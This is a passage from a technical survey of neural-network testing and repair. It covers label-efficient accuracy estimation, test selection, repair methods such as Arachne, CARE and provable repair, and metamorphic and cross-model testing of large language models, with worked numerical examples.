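Their approach, conditioning, divides the inputs into groups that differ in accuracy. Let *H* be 1 if the network is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

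variance of *H* = average variance within the groups + variance between the groups' averages

Suppose the network is right on all images in one half of the data and on 60% in the other. The total variance is 0.16, of which 0.12 lies within the halves and 0.04 between them. Drawing equal numbers of images from each half removes the 0.04, so the tester needs a quarter fewer labels for the same precision.

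The network's confidence is an obvious way to form groups. Li and colleagues put the most confident 80% of inputs in one group, the next 10% in another and the least confident 10% in a third. They spent 20%, 40% and 40% of the labels on these groups, then weighted the results by group size. If the network gets 20 of 20, 34 of 40 and 20 of 40 right, the estimate is

0.8 × 100% + 0.1 × 85% + 0.1 × 50% = 93.5%

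Without the weights, the same labels would give an estimate of 74%. So a sample rich in errors can still give a fair estimate if the tester knows how heavily each group was sampled.

On well-trained digit classifiers, this method reduced the variance of the estimate to between 20% and 38% of that of random sampling. Li and colleagues then trained networks on data in which they had swapped two labels, such as 8 and 0, and the variance rose to about three to four times that of random sampling. It rose because the method assigns only a fifth of the labels to four fifths of the data. If errors are equally common in all three groups, this allocation makes the variance 3.25 times that of random sampling.

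They therefore replaced confidence with the activations of the last hidden layer, which should remain more stable when the data change. They divide each neuron's range into 20 sections and look for a sample that fills the sections in the same proportions as the full unlabelled set. *k*-multisection coverage, by contrast, rewards a suite for reaching every section, however rare. The mismatch for one neuron is the cross-entropy

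−Σ *P*(*z*) · ln *Q*(*z*), summed over all sections *z*

where *P* is the share of all inputs in a section and *Q* the share of the sample. If 60% of all inputs fall into one section and 40% into another, a sample split 60 to 40 scores 0.67, and one split 90 to 10 scores 0.98. The algorithm starts with 30 random inputs. It then draws 300 random groups of five, adds the group that gives the lowest average over all neurons, and repeats this until the labelling budget is used up. The estimate is the share of the chosen inputs that the network gets right.

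In 20 experiments with digits, steering and ImageNet, the variance of the method's estimates was 38% to 71% of that of random sampling, so it needed roughly half as many labels. It also worked on the networks with swapped labels. The benefit was smallest for the most accurate network. Li and colleagues argue that the estimate is unbiased, but they assume that the sample matches the full set perfectly, which a small sample cannot do. However, they measured errors against the true accuracy, so these results already include any bias.

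### Comparisons and new methods in 2026

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of selecting inputs in 1,640 scenarios with images, text and Android apps. Measures that encourage diversity were better for estimating accuracy than measures designed for that purpose, a group that includes Li and colleagues' method. The diversity measures include geometric diversity, neuron coverage and *k*-multisection coverage. Criteria that are poor at finding errors might therefore still help to choose a representative sample, though a result for the whole group does not show that each measure did well.

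Most earlier studies used images, but *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) tested 17 models that classify program code, for example as vulnerable or safe. Choosing inputs by the model's uncertainty again revealed failures early, while choosing them by its internal activations gave more robust estimates of accuracy. Results varied considerably between tasks and models.

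For finding errors, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, add information about what an image shows. They use CLIP, a vision-language model that places images and phrases in a shared space, to find the ten concepts closest to each image. For every concept, they calculate a concept failure ratio from the training data:

CFR = misclassified training images with the concept / all training images with the concept

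If 400 training images contain snow and the network misclassifies 60 of them, the ratio for snow is 0.15. A logistic regression uses the ten ratios, the network's outputs, the DeepGini score and the labels of the nearest training images to predict how likely an error is. An image can therefore rank highly because it shows snow, even if the network is confident.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues count clusters of similar mispredictions instead of single errors. They left out neuron coverage and surprise because earlier studies had found them less effective. With labels for 1% of the test images, the methods reached about this many clusters:

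| Dataset | Labels | CAFD | Best rival | DeepGini | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 75 | 68 | 61 | 22% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 78 | 68 | 68 | 31% |
| ImageNet | 500 | 405 | 380 | 380 | 21% |

The reported improvements measure how much of the gap between the best rival and the maximum CAFD closed. On ImageNet, the best rival fell 120 clusters short of the maximum. CAFD found 25 more clusters than that rival, which closed 21% of the gap but was only a 7% increase in clusters found. CAFD led at all six budgets on all three datasets, but the comparison used only one network per dataset. Not counting the initial training, CAFD took 14 minutes to rank the ImageNet test set, and DeepGini took under two.

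CAFD also learns from the network's mistakes on the training data, so it has little to learn from if the network makes almost none. It cannot learn that crossed sevens cause mistakes if the training data contain no crossed sevens.

Most of these methods assume a fixed budget. *AdaStop* (2026) instead ranks inputs by DeepGini and stops when the estimated error rate no longer justifies the cost of labelling. If a label costs 1 and finding an error is worth 10, labelling is worthwhile as long as more than one in ten labels reveals an error. The rule is sensible for controlling spending, but a low error rate when it stops doesn't mean the remaining inputs are safe. The crossed sevens that the network confidently misreads would still be further down the list. Labelling a small random sample of the remaining inputs would be a useful check.

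## Repairing networks from the failures found

Once people have labelled a network's failures, the developer wants to fix them. Unlike the museum's ticket function, a network that misreads crossed sevens has no single line of code to correct. Its answer depends on many weights, and the same weights also produce its correct answers to other images.

### What a repair should achieve

Repair means changing a trained network so that it stops failing on the inputs that testing found, without breaking what already worked. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, set four requirements. The repaired network should give correct outputs for every listed failure (efficacy) and for similar inputs (generalisation), and behave as before on dissimilar inputs (locality). The repair should also be quick to compute (efficiency).

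Two simple rates measure the first and third of these:

repair rate = failures fixed / failures listed

break rate = correct answers lost / correct answers checked

Suppose a traffic-sign classifier gets 9,900 of 10,000 images right. A repair fixes 80 of the 100 failures but breaks 99 of the images that were right before. The repair rate is 80% and the break rate only 1%, yet the network now gets 9,900 + 80 − 99 = 9,881 images right, so accuracy falls from 99% to 98.81%. To raise accuracy, the repair would need a break rate below about 0.8%. This limit gets stricter as networks get more accurate, because a repair then has fewer failures to fix and more correct answers it could break.

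A developer might accept this repair if the 80 images it fixes show stop signs and the 99 it breaks show parking signs. But the developer could miss the damage, because if the repair breaks 1% of previously correct images, a random sample of 200 of them will include no broken image 13% of the time.

### Retraining on the failures

The most obvious repair is to add the failures, with correct labels, to the training data and train again. Pei and colleagues added 100 of DeepXplore's images to the 60,000 digits used to train LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, labeling the images by majority vote among the networks. After five more passes through the data, accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than with the same number of adversarial examples or randomly selected images.

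These figures are puzzling because the three networks already classified between 98.3% and 99.0% of the standard test images correctly, so none could gain more than 1.7 points. If Pei and colleagues measured accuracy on that test set, an advantage of 3 points is possible only if the networks started out less accurate than the published versions or if retraining on the rival images lowered their accuracy. The comparison also lacks images from DeepXplore's search with the coverage term switched off, so it does not show whether coverage contributed to the gain.

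Yan, Yang and their colleagues later found little benefit in choosing retraining images by coverage. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, choose them by their effect on the loss instead. They start from the observation that training on strong adversarial examples, which have a high loss, makes networks more robust. Because some seed images lead to high losses more easily than others, they compare images by a score they call first-order loss:

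FOL(*x*) = ε · ‖∇*L*(*x*)‖

Here ε is the largest permitted distance from the seed, and ‖∇*L*(*x*)‖ is the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the pixels. With ε at 0.1 and a gradient of length 3, the score is 0.3. A score near zero means the loss has levelled off, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the search has found the strongest adversarial example near that seed.

They derive the score as an estimate of how much further the loss could rise within the permitted distance, but the derivation ignores how far the image has already moved. The full expression is

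ε · ‖∇*L*(*x*)‖ − (*x* − seed) · ∇*L*(*x*)

If an image has already moved the full 0.1 along the gradient, this gives 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, since the image has reached the edge of the permitted region. The score in *RobOT* is still 0.3, so it measures how steep the loss is. Steepness may or may not be a good guide to which images are useful for training.

Wang and colleagues found that retraining on tests selected by FOL produced robustness gains on average 30% to 85% larger than with DeepGini, the uncertainty score, depending on where the tests came from. They used four image datasets and tests from five sources: two gradient attacks, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT. They selected between 1% and 10% of the tests, taking either equal numbers from each part of the FOL range or half from the top and half from the bottom. After retraining, they measured robustness as accuracy on 20,000 adversarial examples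 per dataset.

DeepGini is a weak baseline for this experiment because it tends to select borderline images with a low loss. The experiment also lacks a comparison with random selection, and Weiss and Tonella found that DeepGini barely beats random selection when choosing data for further training.

Wang and colleagues also built a fuzzer that searches for images with very high or very low FOL scores, and compared it with the coverage-guided ADAPT. These are the results after each had run for 20 minutes:

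| Dataset | Tests from ADAPT | Gain in robustness | Tests from RobOT | Gain in robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 8,943 | 54% | 7,226 | 68% |
| Clothing | 21,872 | 27% | 18,527 | 69% |
| House numbers | 33,692 | 35% | 24,864 | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6,947 | 21% | 4,050 | 27% |

ADAPT found more failures on every dataset, but retraining on those failures helped less. The number of failures a tool finds is therefore a poor guide to how useful they are for repair.

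Retraining on a tenth of the tests from the gradient attacks lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.3 points on three datasets. On the house-number dataset, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 87.1%, or about 445 more errors on the test set.

The retrained networks were less robust to unfamiliar failures. The 20,000 adversarial examples used to measure robustness came from the same two attacks, with the same settings, as many of the retraining images. When Wang and colleagues tested networks retrained on those attacks against images from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT, robustness was on average 19% to 26% lower. The CIFAR-10 network retrained on the images with the highest and lowest scores classified only 18% to 25% of the images from these three tools correctly.

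### Retraining a person detector

Most retraining studies use small images with one object each. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) instead retrained YOLOv3, which draws boxes around people in photographs of crowds. They trained it on about 10,000 photographs, searched for failures in another 5,000 and kept 4,370 for testing. They measured performance by mean average precision (mAP), which falls when the detector misses people or reports people who are not there.

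Pavlitskaya and colleagues altered photographs either with ordinary changes, such as to contrast and sharpness, or with an attack that causes many false detections. They counted an altered photograph as a failure if its mAP was at most 60% of the original's, or at most 30% in a stricter version. A drop from 50% to 25% would count under the first rule but not the second. For some of the detectors, they also required the altered photograph to have higher coverage than the original, using neuron coverage, boundary coverage or strong activation coverage.

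The paper gives the improvements as relative changes. Converted to mAP, the averages are:

| Failures used for retraining | Test photographs | Before | Retrained without coverage | Retrained with coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alterations | unaltered | 43.5% | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| Ordinary alterations | attacked | 28.7% | 46.9% | 46.0% |
| Attacks | unaltered | 43.5% | 55.3% | 54.9% |
| Attacks | attacked | 28.7% | 48.0% | 46.9% |

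Coverage made practically no difference. Even the two detectors retrained on ordinary alterations without coverage differed by about 3 points under attack, so gaps of 1 point could easily be chance. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to coverage, because requiring it rules out some failures and so probably left the detectors retrained with it fewer new training images.

It is less certain that the failures themselves caused the improvement. The retraining data included photographs from the 5,000 that the first detector had never seen, and the retrained detectors gained 11 points or more even on unaltered photographs. The additional photographs alone might explain much of the improvement. Pavlitskaya and colleagues did not retrain a detector on the same number of new, unaltered photographs, which would have separated the two effects.

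### Changing only a few weights

Retraining can change every weight in a network, including those that had nothing to do with the failure. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) presented Arachne, which changes only about five weights on average. Sohn, Kang and Yoo recommend it as a temporary patch until the network can be properly retrained.

Arachne first looks for weights that are likely to be responsible. It considers only those leading into the final layer, because changes in earlier layers tend to affect more of the network's behaviour. For each weight it calculates two numbers: the gradient of the loss on the failures, and the weight multiplied by the activation that it passes on. It takes the weights with the largest gradients, 20 for each failure, and drops any weight that another one beats on both numbers:

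| Weight | Gradient | Weight × activation | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | yes |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | yes |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | no, B is higher on both |
| D | 0.2 | 0.8 | yes |

Arachne then uses particle swarm optimisation to search for new values for the chosen weights, starting with 100 candidate sets. In each round, every candidate moves partly in its previous direction, partly towards its own best values so far and partly towards the best values of any candidate so far. The search stops after 100 rounds, or earlier if ten rounds bring no improvement.

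To compare candidates, Arachne runs the network on the failures and on 200 images that it classified correctly before:

fitness = (failures fixed + 1)/(loss on failures + 1) + (images still right + 1)/(loss on those 200 images + 1)

The second part usually dominates. With five failures, the first part can never exceed 6. If the average loss on the 200 images rises from 0.10 to 0.12 while the network still classifies them all correctly, the second part falls from 182.7 to 179.5. Making the network slightly less sure of its correct answers can therefore lower the total by more than fixing several failures raises it, so the search strongly favors changes that barely affect those answers.

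Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne on three image classifiers, for clothing, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. They had stopped training early to leave more errors. Arachne made 30 attempts per network, each to fix one misclassified training image, and succeeded 20%, 63% and 37% of the time, respectively. It never succeeded when they had it change randomly chosen final-layer weights instead, so the choice of weights matters.

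They then gave Arachne five failures of the same kind, such as cats that the CIFAR-10 network took for dogs. It fixed 49% of these cats on average and broke practically none of the 200 protected images. But the search had been looking for weights that kept those very images right. The full test sets of 10,000 images show the damage better, and also allow a comparison with retraining on the same small set of images:

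| Dataset | Method | Test images fixed | Test images broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Arachne | 67.0 | 88.8 | −21.8 |
| Clothing | Retraining | 140.8 | 122.1 | +18.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Arachne | 106.2 | 97.8 | +8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Retraining | 549.0 | 452.0 | +97.0 |

Arachne disturbs the network less than retraining does, as Sohn and colleagues emphasise. On CIFAR-10, about 90 of the images it corrected were cats, and over half of those it newly misclassified were dogs. Its main effect was to make the network more likely to answer "cat". Retraining also changed many answers for cars, horses and other classes. On both datasets, however, retraining introduced fewer errors than Arachne for each image it corrected.

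The comparison somewhat favours retraining, because Sohn and colleagues stopped retraining when accuracy on the test set began to fall. These networks had also not finished training, so any further training was likely to help.

In an experiment imitating a network already in use, Arachne tried to fix 20 failures in a fully trained CIFAR-10 network, one after another. It fixed 15, but accuracy on 5,000 other images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, a net loss of about 115 correct answers. A developer could apply one or two such patches in an emergency, but the accuracy losses accumulate as more are applied.

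The published version, *Arachne Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, replaces the particle swarm with differential evolution, which creates new candidates by combining existing ones. Its patches corrected 61.3% of similar failures that the search had not used, compared with 10.2% for a rival repair technique. This is good evidence that the patches generalise beyond the listed images. *NeuRecover* (2022) uses a record of the network's training to limit how many correct answers a repair breaks.

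### Searching for causes

Arachne repairs wrong answers to particular images. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents CARE, a tool that aims to repair violations of a general property. In the paper's main example, a network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and its chance of predicting a high income differs by 1.30 percentage points between men and women, above the 1-point limit chosen for illustration. CARE also handles safety rules and backdoors. An attacker plants a backdoor by tampering with the training data so that a certain pattern in the input triggers an answer of the attacker's choice.

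To find the neurons responsible, CARE sets a neuron's output to fixed values and observes what happens to the network's behaviour. For a neuron with only two states, its average causal effect is

ACE = E[*y* | do(neuron = 1)] − E[*y* | do(neuron = 0)]

where *y* measures the unwanted behaviour, E is the average over inputs, and "do" means that the tool forces the value instead of waiting for it to occur. If the network breaks a safety rule on 10% of inputs with the neuron forced on and on 4% with it forced off, the effect is 6 percentage points. CARE picks the 10% of hidden neurons with the largest effects and adjusts their weights with a particle swarm, until the property holds or the search stops improving.

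CARE improved fairness by 62% on average. It also reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from over 98% to under 1%, and violations of safety rules to under 1%. The paper reports that the networks kept their accuracy, but it measures the change in behaviour by the difference in accuracy, which can hide many changed answers. For example, a repair that fixes 100 answers and breaks 100 others leaves accuracy unchanged.

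Sun, Sun and colleagues argue that gradients, which Arachne uses, capture only statistical correlations. This seems overstated, because a gradient also describes the effect of changing something inside the network, though only for very small changes. Forcing the value of one neuron at a time can miss causes. If either of two neurons is enough to cause the failure, switching off only one changes nothing, so neither appears responsible.

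The review *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025) extends the criticism to fine-tuning, adversarial training and the removal of weights. It argues that these methods also rely on correlations and often produce fixes that do not generalise. A test of this claim would compare causal and ordinary methods on failures that neither had used, with equal time for both.

### Repairs with a guarantee

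A violation rate just under 1% may still be far too high for a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method guarantees that the repaired network gives an acceptable output for every input on a list, if changing the chosen layer can achieve this.

A weight in a ReLU network affects both the size of a neuron's output and which inputs turn the neuron on. Changing the weight can switch neurons on or off, so the network's output does not vary linearly with the weight, and the right change is extremely hard to find. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this problem by using two copies of the network. The first keeps its original weights and only determines which neurons are on. The second calculates the output, and the repair changes only its weights. For any given input, the output then depends linearly on changes to one layer, so a standard linear programming solver can find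 the smallest change that meets all the requirements.

Their example is a network with one input, one output and three hidden neurons. It outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5, and −1 for 1.5. The repair should move the first output to between −1 and −0.8, and the second to between −0.2 and 0. If Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the changes to the weights leading into the second and third hidden neurons, and Δ₄ is the change to the third neuron's bias, the requirements are

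−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0

The first line requires Δ₂ to be at least 0.6. If the solver minimises the sum of the absolute changes, the answer is Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ = 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0. The outputs are then −0.8 and −0.2, as required.

The same numbers show what can happen to inputs that are not on the list:

| Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | unchanged | unchanged |
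| 0.5 (listed) | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 0.99 | −0.99 | −1.58 |
| 1.01 | −1 | −0.46 |
| 1.5 (listed) | −1 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.07 |

The repair does not affect negative inputs, since they switch on only the first hidden neuron, whose weights did not change. But at an input of 1, the output now jumps by more than 1, because the third neuron switches on there and its output in the second copy no longer starts from zero. The original network had no jumps. The method guarantees the smallest change to the weights, but this does not necessarily minimise the change in behaviour.

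For a classifier, the right class must score higher than every other class on each image, which takes nine inequalities per image when there are ten classes. The solver repairs every image if a solution exists, and can prove that none exists for that layer otherwise. Gradient-based training cannot provide such a proof, so a developer whose fine-tuning fails doesn't know whether different settings would have worked.

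The method can also cover infinitely many inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe a digit classifier whose accuracy drops from 96.5% to 20% in fog. A straight line from a clear image to its foggy version contains every amount of fog in between. A ReLU network divides this line into segments on which its output is linear. If the requirements hold at both ends of a segment, they hold everywhere on it, so the solver needs only the end points. The guarantee covers only that image under that pattern of fog. Computing the linear pieces is practical in large networks for lines, but only in medium-sized networks for flat, two-dimensional regions.

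Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their repairs with fine-tuning, which trains the network further on the new failures alone. They report that their repairs carried over to similar failures with little loss of the network's earlier abilities. This finding is empirical, unlike the guarantee for the listed inputs.

### Telling a repair from a memorised answer

A repaired network can get every listed failure right and still have the same weakness. With the crossed sevens, it might memorize the 40 misread images and still misread a new one. Developers can check for this by testing the repaired network on failures they left out of the repair, but the result depends on how they divide the failures.

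Suppose a fuzzer produces 100 failures by altering five photographs 20 times each. If the developer repairs the network with 80 of them chosen at random and checks it on the other 20, almost every image in the check will be a version of a photograph used in the repair. A network that has memorised the five photographs may pass. Repairing with all 80 versions of four photographs and checking on the versions of the fifth is a much harder test. DeepTest's retraining on fog and rain used the first kind of split, with images from a single drive in both sets.

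New repair methods should also be compared with well-tuned fine-tuning. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that fine-tuning is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, so a comparison with one badly chosen setting proves little. For small networks, it takes little compute to try several settings and mix in some of the original training images to limit forgetting. In the Arachne experiments, even a simple version of retraining corrected more test-image classifications than it made wrong. A specialised repair method has the clearest advantage when retraining is impossible because the training data are gone, or when the network must give the right output for certain inputs.

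### Language models

Arachne's published version also repaired a network that classifies text as positive or negative. This task is close to image classification because the network chooses from a short list of answers, whereas a model that writes text chooses each token (a word or part of one) from tens of thousands.

Changing only the final layer is riskier in a language model. Suppose the model wrongly writes that a museum opens at 9, and a repair raises the weights that favour "10". The same weights help to score "10" in every other sentence, so the model may start giving 10 as the opening time of other museums. Most language models are transformers, which contain feed-forward layers at every stage. A repair method could search those layers for the weights responsible for the error, but most repair methods for neural networks take no account of this structure.

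The measures of success carry over more easily. The listed failure is the question about the museum, similar inputs are the same question in other words, and dissimilar inputs include questions about other museums. A provable repair could ensure that "10" scores highest after a particular prompt. With 50,000 possible tokens, this would require 49,999 inequalities for that prompt alone, and the guarantee would not cover other phrasings of the question.

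## Carrying the methods over to large language models

A digit classifier picks one of ten labels, so a tester can check its answer by comparing two labels. A large language model's answers are harder to compare because it can word the same answer in different ways. If someone asks when a museum opens on Sundays, "noon", "12 o'clock" and "Visitors can come in from midday" may all be right. Testers need a way to decide whether two texts agree before they can use differential or metamorphic testing on such a model.

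The answer can also change from one run to the next. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "noon" has a probability of 0.6 and "10" has 0.3, the same prompt produces "10", the wrong opening time, in about three runs out of ten. Testers can set the software to always take the most likely token, but *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports that some models still choose at random between tokens with equal scores.

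Coverage also gets more complicated. A transformer processes a text token by token, and its attention heads use weighted averages to combine information from different tokens. A text of 500 tokens therefore gives each neuron 500 activations instead of one, and a coverage criterion has to specify which of them count. Companies that sell access to a model usually don't reveal its activations, so outsiders can measure structural coverage only on models with published weights, whereas metamorphic and differential testing mostly need just the model's answers.

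### CheckList

Researchers were already testing language software in this way before chatbots became common. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, presented CheckList, a method for testing models that classify or compare texts. The tester works through a table with linguistic capabilities, such as negation or the order of events, in the rows and three types of test in the columns:

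- A minimum functionality test consists of simple examples with known answers. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces sentences such as "I didn't love the food", which a model should classify as negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

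Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations, so they work on unlabelled texts. Ribeiro and colleagues tried all three types on commercial sentiment classifiers from three companies and on two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. These are some of the failure rates:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
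| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Short neutral sentences | 0.0% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 94.6% | 81.8% |

BERT's accuracy of 92.7% on its standard test set was little indication that it would misread most sentences like the one in the third row. The results in the last row are less serious than they look, because the two research models only chose between positive and negative. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds, but there is little reason to expect a model that has never had to recognise neutral sentences to give them probabilities in that range.

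Ribeiro and colleagues also tested CheckList with practitioners. Those who used it wrote more than twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

The table also works as a simple measure of coverage. With the ten capabilities that the paper suggests and three types of test, it has 30 cells, and an empty cell marks a combination the tester has not tried. This needs no access to the model's neurons, so it works for closed models. However, one test is enough to fill a cell, and the table covers only the capabilities that people think to list. Ribeiro and colleagues call their own list a starting point. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak et al., 2025) draws on CheckList to test in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

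### A paraphrased question

Cho and colleagues write a metamorphic relation as a rule with two halves:

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

Here *f* is the model. If the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ stand in the relation *R*ᵢ, the outputs *f*(*x*₁) and *f*(*x*₂) should stand in the relation *R*ₒ. For a paraphrase, *R*ᵢ holds when the two questions mean the same thing, and *R*ₒ holds when the two answers do. The instructions in the prompt stay fixed, and only the text the model works on changes.

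Suppose the model receives a passage stating that a museum opens at 10 on weekdays and at noon on Sundays, followed by the question "When does the museum open on Sundays?" A tool then rewrites the question and compares the answers:

| Rewritten question | First answer | Second answer | Test result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the Sunday opening time? | noon | 10 | violation | real error |
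| What is the Sunday opening time? | 10 | 10 | pass | missed error |
| What is the Sunday opening time? | noon | Visitors can come in from midday | violation, if the comparison is too strict | false alarm |
| When does the museum open? | noon | 10, or noon on Sundays | violation | false alarm, because the question changed |

Cho and colleagues compared free-text answers by having a small network turn each one into a list of numbers and measuring how similar the lists were. They treated answers with a similarity above 0.8 as equivalent, and used a threshold of 0.4 for relations that require the answer to change. They chose the thresholds by inspecting pairs of answers by hand, aiming to keep 75% of the genuine violations.

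### Half a million tests

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and found 191 relations for 24 language tasks. They built 36 of them into a tool called LLMorph. It used simple code to make changes such as adding typing errors or extra sentences, and a language model, Hermes 2, to write paraphrases and make other harder changes. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 itself on 1,000 texts for each of four tasks, running 561,267 tests in total.

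On average, 18% of the tests violated their metamorphic relation. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama 3.1 and 21% for Hermes 2. It varied more between tasks, from 12% for answering questions about a passage to 32% for identifying how two people or things in a text are related. Tests that swapped the two and expected the opposite answer, such as "child" instead of "parent", had a violation rate of 80%.

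A violation does not always mean the model made an error. Cho and colleagues checked 967 violations by hand and judged 62% of them genuine. (The paper's introduction gives 937, but 967 fits the sampling plan better.) Badly altered inputs were the most common cause of false alarms. For example, a tool meant to misspell a word slightly turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a human reader may not recognise either. The comparison of answers caused other false alarms. In question answering, 31% of false alarms arose because the similarity score treated two answers as different when both meant "unknown". In the task with the highest violation rate, a text can support several answers, such as "son" and "successor" for Charles II's relation to Charles I.

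According to *LLMORPH* (2026), a shorter description of the tool, the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. A tester can therefore avoid many false alarms by choosing relations that have produced few of them. Cho and colleagues checked three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that the models rarely violated counted as much as one they violated often. For this reason, multiplying 18% by 62% to get 11% does not give the share of tests that the models failed.

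The texts came with correct answers, so Cho and colleagues could also compare the two ways of finding errors:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The relations flagged only about a quarter of the cases in which the original answer was wrong, because a model that gets a question wrong often gets its paraphrase wrong in the same way. Cho and colleagues emphasise the 11% in the bottom left, which the labels missed. But most of the relations keep the right answer the same, so a tester with labels could also use those labels to check the answers to the altered texts, and would probably find many of these errors. The benefit came from altering the texts, and the relations themselves are most useful when there are no labels.

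A developer who finds a violation also has no line of code to correct. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an essay from the same group, points out that the developer can reword the prompt or filter the outputs, but the cause may lie in billions of parameters trained on data the developer has never seen.

### The same test ten times

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, a violation might be due to chance. Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Of these, 28% failed in all ten runs and 62% failed in at least six. They concluded that random variation is not a major concern.

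This is reassuring about the violations they had found, but it is little evidence about the tests that passed. If the model gets a paraphrased question wrong in three runs out of ten, a single run will miss the error 70% of the time, and ten runs will miss it 3% of the time.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many such tests there were. About 8% of the repeated tests, or 7,900, failed only in the first run. If that run was no different from the other nine, only a tenth of the tests that fail once in ten runs would have failed in it, so the total would have been about 79,000. The same calculation for tests that failed twice, three times and so on suggests that over 40% of all the tests would have failed at least once in ten runs. A developer who runs each test once before and after an update can compare the overall violation rates, as Cho and colleagues propose, but can't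 conclude much from any single test that changed from pass to fail.

Repeating a test does not separate real errors from false alarms either. In the hand-checked sample, 21% of the real errors and 23% of the false alarms occurred in all ten runs. Among false alarms caused by a badly altered input, 46% did. If the alteration changes the question's meaning, the model will correctly keep giving a different answer.

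### Comparing models

A tester can also give the same question to several language models and look at the cases where they disagree. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a testbed that stores every model's result for each unit of work, so finding disagreements takes only a database query. In one case, the developers tried a second model to save money. It disagreed with the first on one unit, which led them to a wrong translation they had already accepted.

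The paper treats disagreement as a reason to look more closely, because two different outputs may both meet the requirements. It treats agreement as weak evidence, because models share training data and tend to make the same default choices. DeepXplore had the same problem with image classifiers that shared errors, and it may be worse for language models if their developers all train them on the same public texts.

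Models from different companies seem to differ more than models from the same company. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports an attempt to get varied opinions by asking language models to imitate particular experts, using the experts' own writing. This produced little variety, but the answers differed much more between providers than between models from the same provider.

In the same study, three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sorted 825 utterances into categories, and the researchers compared the majority vote with experts' labels. The vote was less accurate when the models disagreed more. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because when three models choose three different categories, at most one can be right and there is no majority to follow. The result still supports sending disputed cases to experts first, but doing so would not catch utterances that all three models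 put in the same wrong category.

Sorting into categories avoids the problem of comparing free text. Gorbett (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, avoids it in another way. A second model reads the first model's answer without writing one of its own, and the tester measures how unexpected the answer is to it. The usual measure of this is perplexity. For an answer of *n* tokens to which the second model gives the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

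perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

If the second model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 to three tokens in the first model's answer, the perplexity is 1.16. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the perplexity rises to 2.92, and the answer is worth checking. Gorbett's other measure is the second model's uncertainty at each position, regardless of which token the first model chose.

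Gorbett designed these measures to catch confident errors, which a model's own uncertainty misses. Using a separate model is sensible, because in the experiment by Khan and T., copies of one small model at different precisions added almost nothing beyond that model's own uncertainty. But an answer can also have high perplexity because it uses unusual words. "Visitors can come in from midday" might have higher perplexity than "10", even when only the first is right.

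### A model as the judge

Testers can also ask a language model whether an answer is acceptable. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) used one model to judge whether answers were truthful and another to detect toxic text. A judge model can recognise that "noon" and "midday" mean the same, which a similarity score may miss. It also lets testers check thousands of answers without labelling each one.

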